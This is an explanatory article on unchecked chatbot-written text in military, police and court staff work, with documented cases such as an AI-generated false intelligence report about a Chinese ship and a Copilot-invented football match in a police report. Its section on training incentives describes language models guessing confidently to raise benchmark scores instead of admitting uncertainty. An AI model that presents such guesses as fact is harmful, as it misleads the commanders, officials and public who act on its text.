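# Unverified AI-written text in military and government staff work

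## Staff work, chat assistants and the errors at issue

Staff work is the research, planning, drafting and coordination that a staff does so that a commander or senior official can decide. It results in staff products such as plans, orders, briefings, estimates, emails and intelligence reports. Officers now draft many of these with chat assistants, which are general-purpose products, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, that respond to typed requests. The assistants write quickly and fluently, but some of what they write is false. Their text is unverified if nobody checks it against its sources or the facts before using it. A false statement in unverified text can reach the person who makes a decision and then the people who carry it out. Police forces and other public bodies have the same problem, because they also rely on documents that one person drafts and another signs.

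### What a staff does

The U.S. Army field manual *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) divides a headquarters staff into sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics, communications and other specialities. Each section advises the commander in its own field, writes its part of plans and orders, and keeps a running estimate, a constantly updated assessment of the state of the operation. A chief of staff, called the executive officer in brigades and battalions, coordinates the sections. Commanders can delegate authority to their staff but remain responsible for everything it does or fails to do.

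No commander could check all of this in person. The Army's order format alone provides for some twenty annexes, which different specialists write. Army trainers want commanders to see even less of the raw material than they do now. In Small Wars Journal's *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2* (2025), John Harrell and three colleagues, who coach and support division staffs in exercises, complained that staffs bring commanders vehicle counts and supply figures instead of conclusions. If 2+4+3=9, they wrote, the staff should brief the nine and keep the two, the four and the three ready as "homework" in case someone wants to verify it.

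That is a sensible division of labour, and it depends on somebody having done the homework.

### One planning cycle

A command process is the sequence by which a headquarters gathers information, turns it into options, decides and issues orders. The U.S. Army's military decision-making process is a good example. It has seven steps in a 2014 manual and in the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders. The Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has since replaced the 2014 manual's chapter on the process. Suppose a division orders one of its brigades to cross a river and secure a town on the far bank.

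When the division's order arrives, the brigade's executive officer draws up a timetable showing which products are due, who prepares them and who receives them. The staff collects the order, maps, intelligence reports and its own running estimates. The commander gives initial guidance, and the brigade sends its battalions a warning order so they can start to prepare.

In mission analysis, the next step, the intelligence section works with the other sections to describe the enemy, the terrain, the weather and the civilian population. The staff also lists its facts and assumptions. The Center for Army Lessons Learned defines a fact as a statement that is true or "considered to be true at the time". An assumption is something the staff has not proved but must suppose to continue planning. For example, the staff might list as a fact that a bridge is standing today but have to assume that it will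 still be standing on Thursday. The executive officer or the operations officer drafts a mission statement. Meanwhile, the commander does a separate analysis, partly to judge the staff's, then reviews the staff's results at a briefing and approves the mission statement.

Planners then develop courses of action, the alternative plans from which the commander will choose. The brigade might use the bridge or ford the river upstream. The planners check whether each course of action is feasible with the time and resources available, and whether its expected losses and risk are acceptable. The staff then plays each one against the enemy's likely responses in a war game, and specialists from different sections look for what would go wrong in their own field.

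The staff compares the remaining courses of action against criteria the commander has approved, often using a matrix of ranks and weights. The U.S. Army warns that these numbers can be highly subjective and that their total is only a partial basis for a decision. If the staff cannot agree on a recommendation, the executive officer chooses one. The staff presents the recommendation, with its assumptions and risks, at a decision briefing, and the commander then picks a course of action, changes one or rejects them all.

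The staff writes the order last. The operations section manages the writing, and the other sections contribute annexes. Before the commander approves the order, the staff compares it with its attachments (the "reconciliation") and with the orders of the higher and neighbouring headquarters (the "crosswalk"). Commanders should review the attachments but normally do not sign them. The battalions then start their own detailed planning from the text they receive.

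Both of these final reviews compare documents with other documents, so if the main order and the engineer annex give the same wrong figure for the bridge, the reviewers will find no discrepancy. The staff has to check information against the world outside the headquarters earlier, mostly when an officer first enters something as a fact. The Center for Army Lessons Learned cautions that errors made early in the process become more of a problem as planning continues. A shortage of time makes this worse, because the staff reuses as much existing analysis as it can and the commander may allow it to develop only one course of action.

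Kuczynski (2023) reports in *Military Decision-Making Process* that, according to observers of Army exercises, staffs that have practised the process beforehand succeed more often. Unpractised staffs, which have the most to gain from a fluent draft, are probably also the least able to judge its quality.

### How a chat assistant produces a draft

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text. Developers run a very large body of writing through it and adjust its internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next fragment, which may be a word or part of one. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Most of a good model's output is true, because its training text contains much accurate writing and developers train it further to give correct answers. But the basic procedure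 does not include looking up facts, and it produces true and false sentences in the same confident prose.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe such tools as probabilistic pattern-matchers that appear intelligent. This is a fair description of the mechanism, but it doesn't tell a staff officer how often a draft will be wrong. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) found that Microsoft's Copilot summarised a handbook and a mission report well. But when they repeated a conversation on a different day about which military documents would benefit from summaries, they got a different list for no apparent reason. Some variation is normal, since the software usually picks among likely fragments of text partly at random.

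A chat assistant is a product built around a language model. Its developers train the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and they add standing instructions that the user does not see. Many assistants also accept uploaded files, search the web or run calculations. From the Green Notebook's *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major* (2025) recommends that staff officers ask a model to draft a first problem statement, outline the mission analysis briefing, or turn their ideas into slides or written orders. One sample request has the model read all available news reports on an earthquake and write talking points for a commander that fit on an index card. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes how instructors and students at the Army's Command and General Staff College tried models in the war game itself.

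Search grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model documents to answer from. Software turns the user's request into a search, selects passages that seem relevant and inserts them into the model's input with the question. The model then writes its answer, often with links to the passages. This brings in information newer than the training text and gives the reader something to check. The answer can still be wrong if the search returns the wrong passage or an old one, if the source itself is false, or if the model adds or drops something as it restates the source. Even when an answer includes links, the officer still has to read the linked passages to check it.

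### The kinds of error

Hallucination is the usual word for a fluent statement from a model that is false or that the model's sources do not support. *Automating OIE with Large Language Models*, an early article on information operations by three U.S. Air Force officers, Sferrella, Conger and Masick, describes a hypothetical military case in which a model supplies false intelligence and a commander makes a wrong decision because of it. Staff work needs more specific terms, because a check that exposes one kind of error will miss another. Each kind can be illustrated with an invented example involving the brigade at the river.

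One type of error is a fabricated fact or source. For example, an engineer officer asks an assistant how much weight a bridge can carry. The assistant answers 70 tons and cites a division engineer survey of 12 May that does not exist. Anyone who tries to open the survey will discover this at once.

A draft may give *a wrong number or unit name*. The survey exists and gives 40 tons, but the draft gives 70, or the draft sends the 2nd Battalion across first when the plan has the 3rd. Such errors are hard to spot by reading because the source is real and the rest of the sentence is right. Distances and map positions are especially suspect. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) used a system called Donovan as its case study and found it deficient in both computational and geospatial reasoning.

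A summary can mislead by omitting a caveat. The bridge survey gives a load limit of 40 tons for one vehicle at a time in dry weather, and the summary keeps only the 40 tons. Every word of the summary is accurate, but a column of trucks could still bring the bridge down. To find the omission, someone has to start from the survey and check what the summary left out.

Whole topics can disappear in the same way. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Thad Weist and Skyler Kepley, describes an experiment at the staff college in which two students did a mission analysis with a set of AI agents while fourteen others did it by hand. The AI-written briefing lacked risk assessments, among other things, and Weist and Kepley traced these omissions to gaps in their instructions to the agents. The agent that wrote the slides worked only from the other agents' products, without direct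 access to the scenario documents, so it could not restore what an earlier agent had left out.

One error is stating an inference as fact. For example, a patrol reports trucks leaving the town at night, and the draft reads "the enemy is withdrawing". The enemy may be withdrawing, or the trucks may be fetching ammunition. In the planning process, this error moves a statement from the list of assumptions to the list of facts, where the staff stops looking for evidence on it. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that an unstated assumption is often more dangerous than a stated one that turns out to be wrong.

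*Outdated information.* A draft may describe a bridge as it was in March, although a flood carried off one span in April. A model's training text ends at some date. For the Copilot version that Johansson and Riihonen queried, that date was October 2023, and they presented their results in May 2025. Search grounding helps if the search can reach the newer report, but it may not be able to reach last night's patrol report.

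People make all of these errors too, but an officer who has misread a survey can usually name it, whereas one who has pasted in a model's paragraph may have no research of their own to point to.

Leaks of sensitive data are a separate risk. Someone who types a classified plan into a commercial assistant creates a security problem even if the reply is entirely accurate, and Johansson and Riihonen treat the security of cloud services as a severe concern. Moving the assistant to a secure government network can prevent such leaks, but it does not correct errors in the replies. The errors at issue here are ordinary mistakes that can mislead a commander, not deliberate misconduct by a model, such as deception or sabotage.

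### Who does the checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, even against contrary evidence. Weist and Kepley warn that a staff may accept a model's text as superior because it is polished and written in fluent doctrinal language. They argue that human validation and proper training reduce the risk, but this assumes that the people checking the text will catch its errors, which automation bias gives reason to doubt.

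Provenance is the record of where a statement came from, including the source behind it and whether a model wrote or altered it. For the bridge, it might include the survey's title and date, with a note that an assistant summarised it. A statement can have flawless provenance and still be false, for example if the engineers measured the wrong bridge. Verification means comparing a statement with evidence independent of the model that produced it. A checker can do this by opening the survey or telephoning the engineers, but not by asking the same assistant whether it is sure.

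In a conscientious staff, somebody used to have to find out about a bridge before writing a paragraph about it. A chat assistant can produce the paragraph before anyone has found out anything, and it looks the same as one based on research. The draft saves the headquarters work if an officer checks it in less time than it would have taken to write. If the officer forwards it unchecked, the checking falls to the executive officer or the commander, who has less time, is further from the sources, and may reasonably believe that somebody has already done it.

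The staff college experiment gives a rough idea of how much time AI can save. The authors estimated that the fourteen students needed about five hours, while the two people using AI agents needed two, one to set the agents up and one to generate the products. That is up to seventy hours of human labour against four, which leaves ample time for checking, but the authors listed no time for it. They rated the AI briefing at 60 percent equivalence to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that depended on graphics. These ratings measure how closely the briefing resembled the other staff's work, which is a poor guide to whether its content is correct, such as whether a bridge will hold.

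## Documented cases of unchecked text reaching decision-makers

There are still few public accounts of false AI text in real staff products, and the strength of the evidence varies widely. The account of the most alarming case, a US intelligence report about a Chinese ship, relies on anonymous sources. The best documented case is a police report about a football match in Birmingham, which a government inspectorate checked claim by claim.

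### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, but shortly before the planned boarding, officials discovered that the claim came from an AI chatbot and was wrong. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people familiar with the episode. Other outlets' accounts draw on theirs.

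The report started with an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, the headquarters for US special operations forces in the Indo-Pacific region. The analyst had intelligence related to the ship's manifest (its cargo list) and asked a chatbot about it. According to the fullest summary, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic emissions) and generated a finding that the cargo included the nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military and apparently looked like any other intelligence product.

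The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing an interception. In the passages that appear in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third person said that military aircraft were already in the air.

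Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they stopped the operation. The ship continued its voyage.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The claim about war is one person's judgement. A boarding would very probably have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but a war would have required many more decisions in both Beijing and Washington.

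CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot test the claim that the report was entirely false, although the officials who called off the boarding presumably knew more. Nobody has said publicly which chatbot the analyst used or what the analyst typed. The names and posts of the people who handled the report between the analyst and the commanders are also unknown, as is whether any of them was supposed to check it. CNN's sources said that officials found the AI involvement when they investigated the report, which suggests that the report did not openly disclose it. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment to Agence France-Presse, according to the agency's story in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China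 ship* (2026).

The involvement of two commands may help explain how the error got so far. The analyst worked for a Pacific headquarters, and the ship was in the Middle East. If Central Command forces were going to do the boarding, as seems likely, the people acting on the report belonged to a different organisation from the person who wrote it. They could not ask that person face to face where the line about nuclear components came from.

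The use of classified signals intelligence also suggests a system on a government network with access to secret material, rather than the public version of a commercial assistant. Such a system would have had real documents to answer from, as with search grounding, but it still gave a false answer.

The chatbot may have invented the nuclear components outright. Or the manifest may have listed something with both civilian and military uses, such as vacuum pumps or high-strength aluminium tube, and the chatbot may have turned a possible use into a definite one. The second error would be harder to catch. An officer who checked the manifest would see at once that an invented item was missing, but would find the pumps listed and might be reassured. To catch that error, the officer would have to ask who was buying the pumps and what for, which is ordinary intelligence work and takes time.

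Officials finally caught the mistake by going back to the underlying intelligence, at about the last point where it could be corrected without serious consequences. The analyst could have made the same check before writing the report, with the ship's data at hand and no aircraft in the air. Nobody has explained what made the officials look again. The margin of safety was larger than it appears if the check was a routine step before any boarding, and smaller if somebody happened to have a doubt.

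### The senators' letter

Three Democratic senators requested an investigation into the case within days. Mark Warner is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Jack Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons leads the Democrats on the subcommittee that funds defence. Targeted News Service carried Reed's announcement of the request on 21 September. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that the senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They asked both men to give inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments, unrestricted access to examine the reported incidents.

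The senators were concerned that agencies had put the speed of AI adoption first. They cited the aborted boarding and a strike in Minab, Iran, as their reasons.

The letter does not confirm CNN's story. Warner and Reed hold posts that give them access to classified briefings, but they cited public reports for both incidents and wrote of "potential" AI hallucination in the ship case. IANS noted that the material they released does not independently establish either failure. The letter could lead to better evidence, because an inspector general with full access could obtain the analyst's exchange with the chatbot and the list of people who received the report. Those records would settle most of the open questions about the ship. As members of the minority party, the three senators could ask for such an inquiry but could not order one.

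### The match that never took place

The police case in Birmingham involved no weapons, but it is much better documented. On 6 November 2025 the local club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv without any visiting supporters. West Midlands Police had recommended that Maccabi's fans get no tickets, and a safety advisory group, through which Birmingham City Council, the police and others assess the risks of large events, had advised Villa accordingly. The decision caused a national row, and the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, asked the police inspectorate to examine the evidence behind it.

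*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter of 14 January from Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, gave Mahmood the inspection's preliminary findings. His inspectors had received about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people, including the chief constable and the Dutch commanders who had policed an earlier Maccabi match. They had also watched recordings of the meetings at which the police planned the event and briefed the advisory group. Cooke stressed that he was judging the force's efficiency and effectiveness, not investigating the conduct of individual officers, and that his views might change as more information arrived.

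British police run a large event through a gold commander, who sets the strategy, a silver commander, who makes the tactical plan, and bronze commanders, who each handle one function, such as intelligence. West Midlands Police at first wanted to accommodate the Maccabi supporters and planned accordingly. On 1 October the force held a video meeting with Dutch police about Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, when there had been serious disorder. Nobody recorded the meeting. The West Midlands officer who attended took notes by hand, turned them into an email and threw the notes away. After holding this meeting and reading official Dutch reports, the force changed its mind about accommodating the fans.

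The silver commander briefed the advisory group orally on 7 October. Cooke had the recording and found nothing materially inaccurate in the commander's own briefing. Three days later the gold commander sent the group's chair a letter that contained inaccurate statements and gave an unbalanced picture of who had done what in Amsterdam. On 16 October other officers briefed the group orally and did not repeat the letter's errors. The group confirmed its advice at that meeting, and the chair wrote to Aston Villa the same day.

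Public criticism followed, and the gold commander asked for an extra meeting on 24 October. The chair wanted a written report for it, setting out the information and intelligence behind the force's assessment. The material had to be robust because the group would treat the meeting as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The silver commander prepared the report, with approval from the most senior level of the force.

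It stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, in the group stage of the Europa Conference League. There was no such match. One interviewee told the inspectors "in clear terms" that the statement came from a Microsoft Copilot search, and called it an AI hallucination. Cooke does not give the wording of the search or say who ran it or when.

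The statement was false but plausible. West Ham did play a European home match in London that evening, but against Olympiacos of Greece and in a different competition. A reader who vaguely remembered the match might have accepted the statement, though looking up the fixture would have revealed the mistake within a minute.

A telephone call would also have exposed the error. The force had consulted the Dutch police because they had experience of Maccabi's supporters. If Maccabi had really played in London two years earlier, the Metropolitan Police would have been an obvious source, closer and working under the same law, but Cooke found that the force spoke only to the Dutch. It seems that nobody used the West Ham match for anything beyond including it in the report, so nobody tested it.

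### The errors around it

Cooke listed eight inaccurate statements in the report, including the one about the West Ham match. He attributed none of the other seven to AI.

| Statement in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | The match never took place |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers over a number of days | Dutch commanders gave the inspectors a figure of 1,200; West Midlands records had about 2,000 |
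| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and wrongly stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police described one flag; official Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions a single assault on one driver; people also attacked and damaged other vehicles |
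| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter went into a canal, apparently at the hands of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Some of these errors resemble language model hallucinations, but as far as anyone has shown, police officers made them without AI help. The Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers to the West Midlands force in a video call, but were referring to an Israeli national team match in Paris. The report applied the figure to a different city. The claim about links to the Israeli military was an inference that came to be stated as fact.

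Seven of the eight statements make the disorder in Amsterdam, or the Maccabi fans' part in it, look worse than the evidence supports. Cooke put this down to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already expects. The claim about the West Ham match is false but doesn't by itself make anyone look worse, which fits the account of it as a machine's mistake that people failed to notice.

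All eight got through because not all of the report's contents had passed through the force's dedicated intelligence structure. The bronze commander for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. As a result, Cooke concluded, the force did not properly validate all the material it relied on. Approval at the top of the force did not make up for this, because a senior officer who reads a finished report can judge whether it is clear and whether the conclusion follows, but is unlikely to know how many Dutch officers were on duty in Amsterdam or whom West Ham played in 2023.

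Poor records made the errors hard to trace. The original notes were gone and there was no recording, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said on 1 October or how the West Midlands officer had understood it. For several other key documents, his inspectors saw no evidence that officers had made notes at the time. Some records were written long after the events they described.

### What the invented match did and did not cause

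The dates give little support to the idea, which many people took from the news coverage, that an AI hallucination got Israeli fans banned from a football match. The advisory group gave its advice on 16 October, but the West Ham match appeared in the report for 24 October. According to Cooke, the oral briefings before that advice did not include it. Some of the report's errors had already appeared in the gold commander's letter of 10 October, but Cooke does not say whether the match was one of them.

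Cooke also wrote that the gold and silver commanders would have had the later report's inaccuracies in mind when they decided what to recommend. This claim is reasonable for the stories about Amsterdam, which the force had been discussing since the start of the month. Whether it is true of the West Ham match depends on when somebody ran the Copilot search.

Even if the commanders believed by then that the match had taken place, they had weightier reasons for their recommendation. The force expected football violence and wide-ranging protests over national and international events. A terrorist had attacked a synagogue in Manchester on 2 October. There had also been significant disorder in Amsterdam, which Cooke took care not to play down. He found no evidence that antisemitism played a part in the recommendation. He mainly criticised the force for overstating the Maccabi fans' share of the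 blame for the disorder and for pressing its case so hard that the advisory group had little choice but to agree. He also faulted it for consulting the local Jewish community only after making its recommendation.

The invented match did its clearest damage later, when it appeared in the document meant to support the decision after the public had begun to question it. Once people knew that one sentence described an event that never happened, they had good reason to doubt the rest.

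The report also reached people outside the advisory group. One officer told the inspectors that the force had drawn its key media messages from the information and intelligence in it. Cooke gave this as an example of how unnoticed inaccuracies led to misleading public statements. He did not say that anybody repeated the West Ham claim in public, but it could have reached the public this way. Staff products in a military headquarters spread in the same way, because other people treat a document as a source once a commander has approved it.

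### The denials

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told Cooke's inspectors that the force had not used AI tools to prepare the report. On 6 January he told the Home Affairs Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the Home Office, the same thing. Both statements were wrong. Guildford corrected the record in a letter to the committee on 12 January, saying he had believed the match came from a Google search and had only just learned about Copilot.

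Mahmood told Parliament on 14 January, the day of Cooke's letter, that she no longer had confidence in Guildford, and he retired two days later. Her reasons covered the force's whole handling of the match, not only Copilot. Cooke saw no evidence of malign intent by any individual officer.

Assuming that Guildford was mistaken rather than lying, his evidence shows how badly a force can lose track of where its information came from. He had weeks to prepare for the committee, and the press had widely reported that the match was fictitious. At least one person in the force knew the source of the sentence, but that information did not reach the chief constable before he testified. He evidently could not have learned it from the report, which did not record that Copilot had supplied the claim. He could also easily have confused a search engine with an AI assistant. Search engines now put AI-written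 answers above their results and AI assistants run web searches, so an officer who "looked it up" may not have noticed which of the two produced the answer.

### Judges' orders and use-of-force reports

Judges rely on law clerks and interns to research and draft the rulings they sign, much as commanders rely on their staff. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a Mississippi law on diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the state law. Julien Neals's ruling in New Jersey, in a shareholders' lawsuit against a drug company, contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions he cited.

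Both judges explained themselves in letters that Senator Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, published that October. In Wingate's chambers, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search assistant, to help draft the order. In Neals's chambers, a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy. Each judge wrote that the draft had gone out before the usual review. This is a common explanation after a mistake, and outsiders cannot verify it. If it is accurate, the two cases provide evidence of what happens when staff skip a review, but little evidence of how well a review would have worked.

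The errors came out quickly because every court ruling goes straight to a losing side whose expert lawyers have a strong motive to check each quotation. Nobody on a brigade's own side reads its orders with that motive before the brigade acts on them.

The use-of-force case concerns the official record rather than a decision. In November 2025, Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, issued an opinion on immigration agents' use of force against protesters and journalists. In a footnote, she described body-camera footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to compile a narrative for a report from a brief sentence about the encounter and several images. Ellis wrote that using ChatGPT this way further undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports did not match the video.

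Her "might" is important, because the footage showed one agent, and people wrote inaccurate use-of-force reports long before chatbots existed. But the method is bad even if the agent is honest. ChatGPT did not witness the encounter, so it had to base anything in the narrative beyond the sentence and the pictures on how such encounters usually go. A typical account might have the crowd advancing and the officer giving a warning. If neither happened, a supervisor or a court will use invented facts to judge whether the force was lawful.

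An officer who writes up a patrol this way creates the same problem for an intelligence section. The analysts would be looking for what was unusual about the patrol, but a model that fills gaps with the usual course of events is likely to make the report describe an ordinary one. Unlike Ellis, who had the video, the analysts may have no second source to compare the report with.

### Why Minab is different

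The reported causes of the strike in Minab, which hit a school, differ from the cause of the ship report, although the senators' letter put the two cases together and public discussion often treats them as examples of one problem. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes the Minab failure to the military missing a note that identified one of the targets as a school. The public reports that the senators cited describe a targeting platform that relied on outdated geographical data. Neither explanation involves a chatbot writing a false sentence. On these accounts, the system passed on old data, and somebody had already recorded the correct information where it did not affect the decision. Comparing the target list with the database would not have caught the error, because the two would have agreed. Preventing such an error requires keeping the database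 current and making sure that corrections reach the people who choose targets. In the ship case, comparing the report with the analyst's intelligence could have stopped the report, because the intelligence did not support it.

The two failures share an underlying cause in the shortage of people who check. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Decoder reports that he also described targeting as a profession that had withered over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill the jobs. A headquarters with too few people to check its work will have trouble with both bad data and bad drafts.

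### How the errors came to light

These cases show that a false statement from a chatbot can get past trained staff and formal procedures and reach people who act on it. The evidence is strongest in the Birmingham case, where an inspectorate traced the statement into an official report. If CNN's sources are right, the ship case shows that this can also happen in decisions about armed force.

These cases don't show how often unchecked text reaches decision-makers, because each error came to light through scrutiny that most staff products don't get. In the ship case, officials checked again before an exceptional and dangerous operation. In Birmingham, somebody leaked the report, and in November The Sunday Times published doubts about it after asking the Dutch police about its contents. Opposing lawyers caught the judges' mistakes, and a camera recorded the agent using ChatGPT. If a logistics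 estimate contains an invented figure and the convoy arrives anyway, or arrives late for what looks like some other reason, nobody investigates the estimate.

This suggests that the known cases are only some of the real ones. A little direct support comes from CNN's sources, who said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive, but no count or details are given. But the coverage may also make AI look like a larger share of the problem than it is, because a false report is probably more likely to make international news if the analyst used AI than if the analyst misread a manifest unaided.

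Nobody has published how many intelligence reports analysts wrote with AI that spring or how many of those contained a serious error, so the cases can't be used to calculate an error rate. The analyst's report that CNN covered could be one bad report in fifty or one in fifty thousand.

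## How a false statement enters a document and survives review

How developers train models and how staffs pass documents along explain much about why false statements arise and why reviewers miss them.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues traced language models' fluent but false statements to two stages of training. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

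In the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, it soon gets spelling and grammar right because they follow patterns that recur in millions of documents. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so if the training text mentions someone's birthday only once or not at all, the model cannot work it out. It will still produce a date, because it has processed countless sentences in which a date follows "was born on". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares this to pet photographs. Software can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no amount of training will let it determine a pet's birthday from a photograph.

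Kalai and colleagues made this precise by comparing writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. They proved that a model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting a test set of half valid statements and half random errors. Where there is no pattern to learn, the model sorts about half the statements wrongly, so the lower limit on its writing error rate approaches 100 percent. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text, which this stage of training encourages.

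The researchers derived a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who estimated how much of a population a sample had missed by counting what turned up in it only once. The result holds even if every sentence in the training text is true, but it doesn't explain every error. Models have often invented book and article titles, even though real titles usually appear in many places. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

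Staff work relies heavily on facts that appear once or never in a language model's training data. The load limit of a minor bridge or the cargo of a particular ship may be recorded in only one document, which may be classified.

Later training should teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, and to some extent it does. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on reward guessing instead. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions, is certain of 60 answers, and has a one-in-four chance on each of the other 40. If it declines to answer those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, its expected score is 70, but it also makes 30 false statements on average. If each wrong answer loses a point, guessing lowers the expected score to 40, and if each loses three points,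 to minus 20.

If a wrong answer loses *L* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1+*L*). That threshold is one half for a one-point penalty and three quarters for a three-point penalty. With no penalty, guessing raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of search-grounded systems, deducts four points for a wrong answer, so a system does best to answer only when it is at least 80 percent sure.

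Results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show the effect. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined to answer 52 percent. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model first, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the scores per hundred questions would be minus 51 for the older model and minus 4 for the newer one. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

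The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from test scores. The argument is also convenient for developers, since they decide for themselves what to reward in training. Human raters may contribute too. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. OpenAI points out that false statements are still not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

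When a model guesses, the reader usually can't tell. Nicholas Clark, a former special operations intelligence officer who teaches mathematics, gives an example in CTC Sentinel (2025), West Point's journal on terrorism. If a user asks for the next word after "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", a model will assign a high probability to "dog". A ten-word continuation is much less certain, but the model supplies it without any warning. Commanders routinely ask analysts how sure they are, and an analyst who has pasted in such text has no basis for an answer.

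Acronyms, which are common in military documents, can lead an AI assistant to make the same kind of guess. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants what PGGB stands for and got three different wrong expansions, including an investment fund that supposedly trades on the New York Stock Exchange.

An officer can tell an assistant to answer only if it is sure, but this works unevenly. Kalai and colleagues tried it on four leading models of late 2025, and all four declined more questions when the instructions required more confidence. But when the required confidence was 75 or 90 percent, they still guessed so often that declining every question would have scored better. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. When the required confidence was 75 percent, telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised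 the share of questions they declined from 20 to 91 percent. With that wording in place, however, raising the required confidence from 50 to 90 percent made almost no difference. Larger models may do better, but an assistant's apparent caution is weak evidence that the answers it does give are right.

### From query to order

Suppose the brigade at the river is considering the ford upstream of the bridge, and an intelligence analyst asks an assistant whether trucks can use it. No available document gives the ford's depth, and the assistant's search returns a water survey of a different crossing ten kilometres away. Assistants with search can still guess when a search fails, and this one answers, with a link to the survey: "The ford is about 0.7 metres deep and probably passable for trucks in dry weather." The real depth is 1.4 metres. The answer already omits the most useful information,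 which is that nobody in the headquarters knows the depth.

The analyst copies the sentence into a draft and shortens it to "The ford is 0.7 metres deep and passable for trucks in dry weather," dropping the words "about" and "probably". The analyst leaves the link in the chat window, so the draft has no source. Anyone who had opened the link would have seen that the page named a different crossing.

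Next, the analyst asks the assistant to put the draft into the unit's standard report format, as the analyst in the Chinese ship case reportedly did. The report now has a serial number, a date, numbered paragraphs and the intelligence section's name at the top, but nothing to show that a model wrote it. Readers have good reason to trust this format, because until recently only a trained person could fill it in. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in Harvard's Misinformation Review, warns that people may unknowingly rely on AI text and treat it like a traditional source. In a survey it cites, 99 percent of Americans had used a product with AI features, but only 64 percent realised it.

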